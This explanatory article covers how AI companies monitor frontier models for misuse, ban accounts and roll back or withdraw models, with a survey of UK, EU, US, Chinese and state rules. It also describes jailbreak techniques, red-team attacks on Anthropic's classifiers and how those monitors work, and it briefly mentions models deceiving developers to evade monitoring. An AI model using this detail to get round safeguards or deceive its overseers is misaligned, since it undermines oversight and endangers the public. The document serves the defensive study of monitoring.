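# Misuse monitoring, account removal and emergency rollback of frontier AI models

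## Monitoring, account removal and rollback: what the terms mean

Misuse monitoring, account removal and emergency rollback are measures that AI companies take against harmful use of a model after its release. Monitoring means checking users' requests and the model's answers for signs of such use. Account removal takes access away from the users responsible. Rollback replaces the released model with an earlier version, and where no earlier version would help, the company can end access to the model altogether. The measures matter most for frontier AI, which the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day.

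Developers, the companies that train the models and decide how to release them, also test for dangers before release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two reasons why this testing cannot catch every danger. Tests miss some risks because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to test in advance. A model can also become more dangerous after release, when people outside the company work out how to connect it to new tools or make it act over many steps on its own.

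### How people reach a model

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and its users never hold a copy. The simplest way to use one is through the developer's own app or website, such as ChatGPT. A business can instead have its own software send requests to the model through the API (application programming interface), or rent the model from a cloud host, for instance through Amazon Web Services' Bedrock. Some people use a model inside a product that another firm has built on it, without dealing with the developer at all. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applies its *Usage Policy* to people on all of these routes. Like other developers, though, it can see activity on some routes better than on others.

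In its own app, the developer holds the account, stores the conversations and can change or cut off the service directly. Over the API, it usually sees the same text, but for a limited time and subject to contract. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, by default keeps logs of API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Some business customers obtain approval for "zero data retention", which means that OpenAI leaves their content out of the logs and they must make sure that their own users follow its rules. Automatic checks can continue under such an arrangement. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, they apply to all traffic in real time even where the company stores nothing. But without logs the developer can't review past requests, and some attacks, as Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, become visible only across many requests.

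A cloud host can prevent a model's developer from monitoring its use directly. AWS runs its own copy of each Bedrock model in accounts that the developer cannot access, so the developer sees neither logs nor prompts. AWS checks the traffic itself and, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, may pass on the resulting statistics. Contracts can give the developer more access. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days and have people review them, as InfoQ reported in *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Under the later terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores the text for up to 30 days, may review it itself and does not share it with Anthropic. The developer presumably also needs the host to act in order to replace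 or remove a model on such a service.

When another firm builds a product on a developer's model, the developer receives requests from that business customer and cannot tell which end user wrote each one unless the customer attaches an identifier. Anthropic leaves this choice to the customer and asks that any identifiers be scrambled so that they do not reveal a name. It also advises customers to warn, slow down or suspend their own repeat offenders. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company can use an identifier to hold back one person's answer while it runs further checks, or to block that person from its models, though it cannot currently lift the block for an individual. If a customer does not supply identifiers and OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity, it may temporarily cut off the customer's whole organisation.

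Account removal and rollback are, for practical purposes, measures for hosted models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines. In *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls monitoring, access limits and later repairs "largely infeasible" once weights are public, and adds that users can retrain such a model until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer can still try to enforce its licence, as the UK government points out, and a firm that hosts an open-weight model for others can filter requests and close accounts like any other host. But a customer who loses an account there can download the model instead, and nobody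 can recall the copies already made.

### Misuse and a model's own faults

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model for harm or in breach of the developer's rules. The UK government's examples include cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it acknowledges that the distinction between misuse and legitimate use can be ambiguous. A security tester and a criminal may send the same request to find a flaw in a program, and the developer usually cannot see what each intends to do with the answer.

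A model can also cause harm that no user intended. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it produced false information. O'Brien and colleagues cite both as early examples of shutdowns. Closing accounts would not have fixed Galactica's false output, because it did not come from misuse. Rollback and withdrawal act on the model itself, so they can address both misuse and unintended harm.

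A company may have to act before it knows whether a user or the model itself is causing the harm. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a network of AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps) that searches for trade secrets about computer chips, while nobody is sure who started it. The company in the scenario caps the number of prompts per hour, which slows the agents down whoever or whatever is behind them. But safeguards against misuse are designed for a hostile user and a model that works as intended, and AISI warns that they are not suited to a model that deliberately works against them.

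### Classifiers and how they fail

No developer can have staff read every conversation, so monitoring relies heavily on classifiers. As AWS defines it, a classifier is a smaller automated system that processes a request or an answer and assigns it a type of harm and a level of confidence. The developer decides whether, at each confidence level, the system lets the request through, blocks it or sends it to a human reviewer.

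However strictly the developer sets the classifier, it will miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, which are known as false positives. A stricter setting reduces misses but increases false positives. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, treats this trade-off as inherent. Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases better, but they are slow and have to read people's private messages.

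Monitoring can wrongly flag a person as well as a request. A toxicologist whose question is wrongly blocked once loses one answer. If it happens ten times in an afternoon, the toxicologist begins to look like an attacker, because the UK government suggests that developers treat a run of blocked requests as evidence of attempted misuse. In the same document, it asks developers to take care not to restrict genuine users, such as safety researchers who provoke a model on purpose.

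Harmful requests also get through because of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. One technique is to send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, from narrow ones, which yield some information in specific circumstances. The company suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, developers need a fallback for when blocking individual answers fails.

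### From one answer to a whole model

The available responses differ in what they act on and how fast they work. The speeds below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Response | Acts on | Speed | Innocent users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an answer | One request | Seconds | Those whose harmless request resembles a harmful one |
| Suspension (temporary) or ban (permanent) | One account, or a group of accounts that one actor runs | At once if automatic; hours or days if a person reviews the case | Those mistaken for offenders, and colleagues who share the account |
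| Restriction | One feature, or one class of users | Hours to days | Everyone who relied on the feature |
| Rollback | The current version of a model | Hours, if the developer has prepared for it | Everyone who relied on the newer version |
| Withdrawal | The whole model | Hours, but the model may be gone for weeks | All its users |

Steps between blocking an answer and suspending an account include a warning, a cap on the number of requests and a stricter filter for that account. O'Brien and colleagues list restrictions on the model itself, including shortening the text it can process at once, cutting its access to the web and forbidding its use where a failure could be dangerous. A rollback helps only if the earlier version does not share the weakness. If this is unclear, the developer may have to withdraw older versions too and send requests to a different fallback model.

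The choice of measure matters because a wider one affects more innocent users. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that complying required disabling both models for all customers. It said "hundreds of millions of people" had access to the model it was recalling. A shutdown can also break products that other firms have built on a model, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries this may lead to deaths. They also expect developers to become more reluctant to withdraw a model as more customers depend on it. Tay and Galactica were easy cases in this respect because hardly anything depended on them.

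The narrowest measure is not always the right one. In another scenario in *Deployment corrections*, people use a leaked model to produce jailbreaks against a rival model faster than the rival model's developer can repair the filters. The developer considers keeping the service open for trusted customers but decides against it, because attackers could break into their accounts. Removing users may be enough when a few identifiable people are responsible, but if anyone can copy the method, new accounts will replace the closed ones and the developer has to act on the model.

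### An invented case

Suppose a developer offers a model through its API and through a cloud host. A software firm (the business customer) has used the API to build a coding assistant, and a man (the end user) subscribes to it. He asks the assistant for a program that will lock a hospital's files until the hospital pays. A classifier gives the request a high score for cybercrime, and within seconds the assistant returns an error that only he notices.

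He tries again, forty times in an hour, with slightly different wording. The developer's systems flag the pattern. Since the software firm attaches an identifier to every request, the developer can suspend this one subscriber without cutting off the firm's other customers. The next day a reviewer reads the stored prompts and finds nearly the same text under eleven other identifiers. She concludes that one group is behind all twelve and bans them. The prompts name a particular hospital, so the developer also makes a referral, which means it reports the matter to the police on its own initiative. One of the twelve turns out to be a security tester hired by the hospital to probe its defences. He appeals, sends in his contract and regains access after three days.

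A week later the group posts a jailbreak on a public forum. It works for almost any request about hacking, and hundreds of new accounts use it. Some of them come through the cloud host, where the developer cannot read the prompts and depends on what the host passes on. The developer can no longer ban accounts fast enough. It therefore restricts the model and switches off its ability to run code, except for emergency services and a few other customers on a list drawn up in advance. All other customers lose the feature that afternoon, including programmers who have done nothing wrong.

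The model still writes working attack code, so the developer prepares a rollback. It tests the previous version and finds that the same jailbreak works on it. The developer withdraws both versions, asks the cloud host to disable its copies, informs the regulator (the public authority that supervises such companies) and sends all requests to a weaker fallback model, which causes the coding assistant to make more mistakes. Its subscribers, nearly all of whom have never asked for anything harmful, wait three weeks while the developer retrains its classifiers and outside testers confirm that the jailbreak no longer works.

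## What governments ask developers to do

The developer in that invented case had to decide how long to keep prompts, whom to ban, when to go to the police and who could take the model offline. Governments have given companies little detailed advice on these decisions. The most complete list of advice is still the document the UK government published on 27 October 2023, five days before it hosted an international summit on AI safety.

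The government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, and it wrote the document to help readers judge them. The document describes nine processes that a good policy might contain. Many leading companies had committed to six of these in July 2023, which did not include preventing and monitoring misuse. The government added this process because it thought that managing the risks would probably take more than the companies had promised.

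None of this was law. The government wrote that the document "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted" and described it as a menu for a very small number of companies. It also conceded that some items might be technically infeasible or undesirable. The chapter on misuse covers models offered through an API, since developers of open-weight models have few of these tools.

### The UK's six practices on misuse

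In this chapter, the government first asks developers to find out how people misuse models, including competitors' models. If criminals have used a rival's model for phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving away passwords, for instance), a developer has reason to expect the same misuse of its own model. The government suggests that developers publish overall figures, such as the rate of harmful requests their filters catch and the number of users they ban. It also asks them to choose a retention period for usage logs, without proposing one. It argues that investigators of a severe case may need logs from several months back, but that long storage can intrude too far on privacy. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days, which would be too short for such an investigation.

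The government also suggests filtering the model's inputs and outputs. An input filter stops a request for help with building a weapon before the model processes it, and an output filter stops the instructions before they reach the user. Developers can also use a tool that rewrites a harmful prompt so that it produces a harmless answer. The government advises them to compare several methods, combine them where that helps, and train the filters on data that includes known jailbreaks. It also warns about sharing filters, because someone who obtains a classifier that scores how aggressive a text is can use the scores to train a more aggressive model.

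Developers can also change the model so that the filters have less to catch. They can fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of appropriate answers or on feedback from people or another AI system. They can place a standing instruction before every conversation to ignore requests to cause harm. With a method called rejection sampling, the model writes several answers, a scoring system rates how harmful each one is, and the user sees only the least harmful. That answer may still be dangerous, so a developer using this method also needs an output filter.

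Of the practices, the one on user access is the closest to a procedure. When an account shows suspicious patterns, the developer can investigate and respond with anything from a warning to a ban. The government does not say how much evidence each step needs. It asks developers to explain their policies so that users can understand why they lost access, and to let users appeal if they think the company misapplied its rules. A user might also recover access by supplying evidence that justifies the behaviour, as the security tester did with his contract. The government sets no deadline for deciding appeals and does not ask for an outside reviewer.

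Banning a user achieves little if they can simply open a new account. The government therefore proposes know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which the developer verifies who a user or client organisation is. Most users would face light checks, and the developer would verify identity only where the risk is higher: for models with more dangerous capabilities, for access with fewer safeguards or for very heavy use. Developers could reserve some services, such as permissive filters and fine-tuning, for verified users at established companies, non-profits and universities. This would presumably exclude independent researchers and new firms, and the government acknowledges that registration reduces privacy and access.

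Under the same practice, the government asks developers to set a protocol in advance for when they will volunteer information about users to the authorities and how they will answer official requests for data. It gives the example of volunteering information about a user who may be attempting to cause grave harm. It does not specify how likely the harm must be, how quickly the developer should report it, or which authority should receive the report.

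The government wants developers to be able to roll back or withdraw a model rapidly in response to "egregious, widespread or consistent harms". Developers should build the means to switch versions and test them in periodic dry runs. They should also settle in advance who must approve the step, which kinds of misuse would justify it and how quickly it must happen. Customers should know beforehand that a model may be withdrawn, especially if they use it where a failure could endanger people. The government doesn't specify the approver, the kinds of misuse or the deadline, so a plan that let the chief executive decide within a month would still follow its advice.

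Finally, the government asks developers to keep measuring how well their safeguards work and what drawbacks they have for users, including bias, loss of privacy and limits on discussing sensitive subjects. To estimate how often a filter blocks harmless text, a developer can have people check a sample of blocked requests and answers. It can also compare models with and without the safeguards on ability, efficiency and user ratings, and interview users about privacy. Random audits of the logs and attacks by hired testers would show how much misuse gets through and how long the company takes to notice. This practice is a check on the other five, since nearly every measure in them would be easier to justify if nobody counted the people it affected by mistake.

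### International codes and the American draft guidance

Three days after the UK document appeared, the G7 countries published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code asks developers to monitor for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, take appropriate action and keep records of the reports they receive. It also encourages them to share information about incidents with one another and governments. It gives no specific advice on account removal or rollback, so it adds little to the UK's list beyond the endorsement of seven governments.

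Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each promised to define thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, to set out what it would do if a model reached them and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy the model at all. That last promise would give a company grounds to withdraw a model whose risks turn out to be worse than expected, but the commitments do not describe how to do so. They also do not cover suspending users or hearing appeals. The companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody can fine them for breaching one.

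The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, published a first draft of its guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. One of the objectives it sets for developers is to collect and respond to information about misuse after release. Schuett, Williams and colleagues commented on the first draft in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They asked for advice on monitoring AI agents. They also wanted companies to report certain information directly to the government and to adopt the UK's idea of a written policy on what they will share and with whom.

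Schuett and colleagues complained mainly about the scope of NIST's guidance. NIST had taken its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The definition covered large models that performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. They estimated that developers had released at least 180 models that met the size criterion, few if any of which were seriously dangerous at the time. A small company could not easily tell whether the guidance applied to it. They suggested one possible threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training, a figure that California later wrote into law.

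### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act applies stricter duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

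The Act does not turn "undue delay" into a number of days for these models. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does. A company that has signed it must send a first report within:

- two days of learning that its model may have been involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's weights;
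- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

It then updates the report at least every four weeks and files a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The Code lists detection methods signatories can choose from, including privacy-preserving analysis of logs, searches of public forums and known malware, and records of users who break the usage rules. It mentions access for vetted users as one possible safeguard. Signatories must also act if a model's risks become unacceptable, restricting, withdrawing or recalling it where necessary. Like the UK, the EU lets companies decide how to ban users and hear appeals, at least in this chapter of the Code. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do.

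Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can, where it considers this necessary and appropriate, require a provider to bring a model into line with the Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The UK document did not propose this power. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, and recall as getting a system back from those who already have it or disabling it for them. Switching off a hosted model for everyone would therefore be closer to a recall under the Act, although developers usually call it a withdrawal.

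The Commission has been able to enforce these provisions since 2 August 2026. A provider that ignores a measure under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the process can be too slow for an emergency. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, during which the Commission can accept commitments and make them binding. The Commission may also want to evaluate the model itself before it acts. In the invented case, the jailbreak spread within days, and the developer would probably have had to withdraw the model long before the Commission could order it to.

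### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

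Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, with death or bodily injury as the result;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

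A catastrophic risk means that the model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers only harm that arises in certain ways, such as when the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

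Most of the misuse that developers deal with falls well below the reporting threshold in California's SB 53. The gang that tried to write ransomware for a hospital would not have triggered a report, because people directed the model and the attack never took place. The developer could have banned the twelve users, or done nothing about them, without telling the state. SB 53 also sets no rules for suspending users and does not let the state order a model off the market. It does require large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they identify and respond to critical incidents, and the state can penalise them for breaking it. A company that included a voluntary rollback plan in its framework would therefore make the plan enforceable, which may give companies a reason to keep such plans vague.

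New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. A developer active in both states will in practice have to meet the shorter deadline for incidents that both laws cover. Because the 72 hours start only once the company has made that determination, a slow investigation also delays the report. The governor's office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

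### China's duty to act against users

China had binding rules on how providers deal with misuse before the UK published its list. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity must take measures such as warning the user, limiting functions, or suspending or terminating the service. It must also keep the relevant records and report the activity to the authorities. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem (for example, by retraining the model) and report it to the authorities.

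China's steps resemble the UK's, ranging from a warning to a ban, but Chinese providers must take them and must also report the user. The duty applies to illegal conduct whether or not it threatens grave harm, and because Chinese law forbids a good deal of political speech, it covers conduct that the UK document would hardly have counted as misuse. However, Article 11 forbids providers to unlawfully keep prompts and usage records that could identify the user. Providers must also run a complaints system and publish how long they take to respond, though the Measures do not create a specific right to appeal a ban. The authorities punish violations under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws do not cover a violation, the authorities can issue a warning or order the provider to correct the problem, and in serious cases order it to suspend the service.

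### The US federal government

Federal policy has mostly relied on agreements with the companies. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. The order states that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

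The White House order's section on misuse tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, under existing laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud. Developers hold much of the evidence for such cases, but the order does not require them to look for it, preserve it or hand it over. It also does not cover closing accounts or preparing a rollback. Ten days after the order, the government nevertheless used export controls to force the suspension of two Anthropic models.

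On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and has four layers. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

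The accord's text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is mainly about what models do. Companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Only the general promise to monitor for cyber, biological and chemical dangers touches on criminals who deliberately use a model to hack. None of the four layers covers user accounts, appeals or rollback. An auditor could still examine a company's misuse detection, but according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories have no common auditor or prescribed testing method. They agreed to meet regularly and work out standards.

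In December, after a meeting with the six companies, the White House announced that they would form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. The White House set no penalty for missing these dates. The accord may still acquire some legal weight. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that such commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. The executive order of the same day, by contrast, changes the government's vocabulary and imposes no duties on companies.

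A planned US federal reporting system may come closer to the UK's list. Trump's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. It plans to develop "protocols and mechanisms" for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, will build the system (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

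The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". For now they have no new rule to back this up, and NDTV reported that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. However, the charter proposes to examine whether the law should require companies to report breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a duty would be much broader than California's, which applies only once a grave danger or injury has appeared. It would also need a threshold, because people constantly try to jailbreak popular models and a government that required a report of every attempt would receive far more than it could read. The threshold could follow Anthropic's distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks.

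The table sets these instruments side by side. "Nothing specific" means that a general duty to reduce risk may still apply.

| Instrument | Detection and reporting | Accounts | Rollback or withdrawal | Who is bound | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK document (2023) | Filters, log retention, published misuse figures, protocol for telling authorities | Graded measures, reasons, appeals, tiered KYC | Dry runs; approvals, triggers and timeframes set in advance | Nobody | None |
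| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Monitor for misuse; record and share incidents | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nobody; developers may adopt it | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Assess risk against the company's own thresholds | Nothing specific | No deployment if risk stays intolerable | Signatories, by promise | None |
| NIST AI 800-1 (second draft, 2025) | Collect and respond to information about misuse | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Nobody | None |
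| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (2025) | First incident report in 2 to 15 days | Vetted access as one option | Restrict, withdraw or recall if risk becomes unacceptable | Signatories | None of its own; serves to show compliance with the AI Act |
| EU AI Act, Articles 55 and 93 | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Nothing specific | Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall | Article 55: providers of models with systemic risk; Article 93: providers of general-purpose models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
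| California SB 53 | Report critical incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Developers above 10^26 training operations | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Report incidents in 72 hours | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Large developers | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
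| China's Interim Measures (2023) | Stop, remove and report illegal content | Warn, limit, suspend or end service; keep records; report | Retraining as a remedy; authorities can suspend the service | Providers to the public in mainland China | Under existing laws; otherwise warning, correction order or suspension |
| US executive order (June 2026) | Optional government access before release | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Federal agencies; developers may take part | None for developers |
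| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal monitoring, outside audit, board oversight | Nothing specific | Nothing specific beyond fixing problems | Six signatories, by promise | None |

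## Detecting misuse while a request is being handled

The UK government asked developers to filter what goes into a model and what comes out, but it did not say how accurate the filters should be. Developers have since published their own measurements. Filtering is difficult because a filter has to judge a request within moments, usually without knowing who sent it or why, and most requests that look suspicious are harmless.

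### The path of one request

If a user asks a hosted model how to produce a nerve agent, the model itself should refuse, because its developer has trained it to. Refusal training used to teach models either to comply or to refuse. OpenAI considers this badly suited to fields such as biology, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one dangerous. It therefore trained GPT-5 with "safe-completions", which rewards safe answers instead of asking the model to classify the user's intent.

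Training a model to refuse harmful requests requires no extra system, but jailbreaks often defeat this training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) found that a Claude model without further protection refused only 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts. Training has improved since then. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Developers can also filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all of it would make the model much less useful to scientists and doctors, and that users can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

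An input classifier can catch a plainly harmful prompt that the model would have answered, but it cannot determine what the answer will contain. An output classifier checks the answer while the model is producing it. Sharma and colleagues built one that estimates, after every token (a word or part of a word), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer once this estimate passes a threshold. Waiting for the full text would make harm easier to judge, but users of chatbots and coding tools expect to see words immediately.

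Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. OpenAI has added a check on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. If the activations resemble the patterns that precede harmful content, the system pauses the answer while another check reads the text, then resumes or blocks the answer.

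The developer can also reroute a flagged request to a fallback model. When a classifier flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 5 answers it. A toxicologist with a harmless question gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none, and an attacker gets help only from a model that Anthropic considers less dangerous.

Users need to know when a safeguard gives them a weaker answer. At launch, Fable 5 silently gave worse answers to people who asked for help with training frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics objected so strongly that Anthropic soon switched to openly sending these users to an older model. A researcher who isn't told could mistake the weaker answer for the best Fable can do.

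### Why most alarms are false

Because misuse is rare, most of the alarms that even an accurate classifier raises will be false. In a hypothetical example, a developer handles 1 billion conversations, of which 10,000 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises 9,500 true alarms and about 1 million false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is correct.

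In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *r* the share of these that the classifier catches (its recall) and *f* its false-positive rate, then:

share of alarms that are true = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, *f* largely determines the result. In this example, halving the false-positive rate would remove 500,000 false alarms, while catching every harmful conversation would add only 500 true ones.

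Developers therefore often use two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious conversations to a slower, more accurate one. If the second classifier keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 9,000 true and 10,000 false alarms remain, so nearly half are correct. At five minutes per alarm, human review would fall from about 84,000 hours to 1,600. However, the system would miss about 975 harmful conversations instead of 500.

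This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If the same harmless words trigger both, the second will confirm the first one's false alarms. The result also depends on how common misuse is, which no developer can know exactly. If one conversation in a million were harmful, the same two stages would leave about 900 true alarms and 10,000 false ones.

A single alarm is better grounds for blocking an answer than for closing an account. Sending 10,000 innocent people to a weaker model for one answer does modest harm, but banning them on the same evidence would be much worse. Repeated alarms are stronger evidence of misuse. Someone who makes 40 attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of escaping the first classifier, has an 87% chance of getting at least one past it. But that person will also set off about 38 alarms, which the developer can find later when it analyses stored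 usage.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content. For example, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes sample requests and answers for each entry. Anthropic then expands this set by translating and rewording the samples and adding known kinds of jailbreak. When a new danger appears, staff can change the list and generate new training data.

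Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. For the first, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to produce answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company estimates that the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests.

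The second version was more practical and covered chemical weapons. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model on its own. It raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Because people attacked the strict prototype and automated tests measured the practical version, the study does not show that one system could both withstand thousands of hours of human attack and rarely refuse ordinary requests.

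Its successor came closer. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, again using paid attackers and questions about the same kinds of weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
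|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The last design takes little extra compute because its first stage is a linear probe, which uses activations the model already computes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Using even a small separate model as the classifier would take about 8 billion.

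The training labels apply to whole conversations, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful conversation may begin with ten harmless sentences, and a naive training method would teach the probe to flag these too. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to indicate harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger an alarm.

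In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. For these, the system combined the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%, and flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. The probe can flag so many exchanges because a flag leads only to a second check. The two stages also complement each other. Their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers, which suggests that they make different mistakes.

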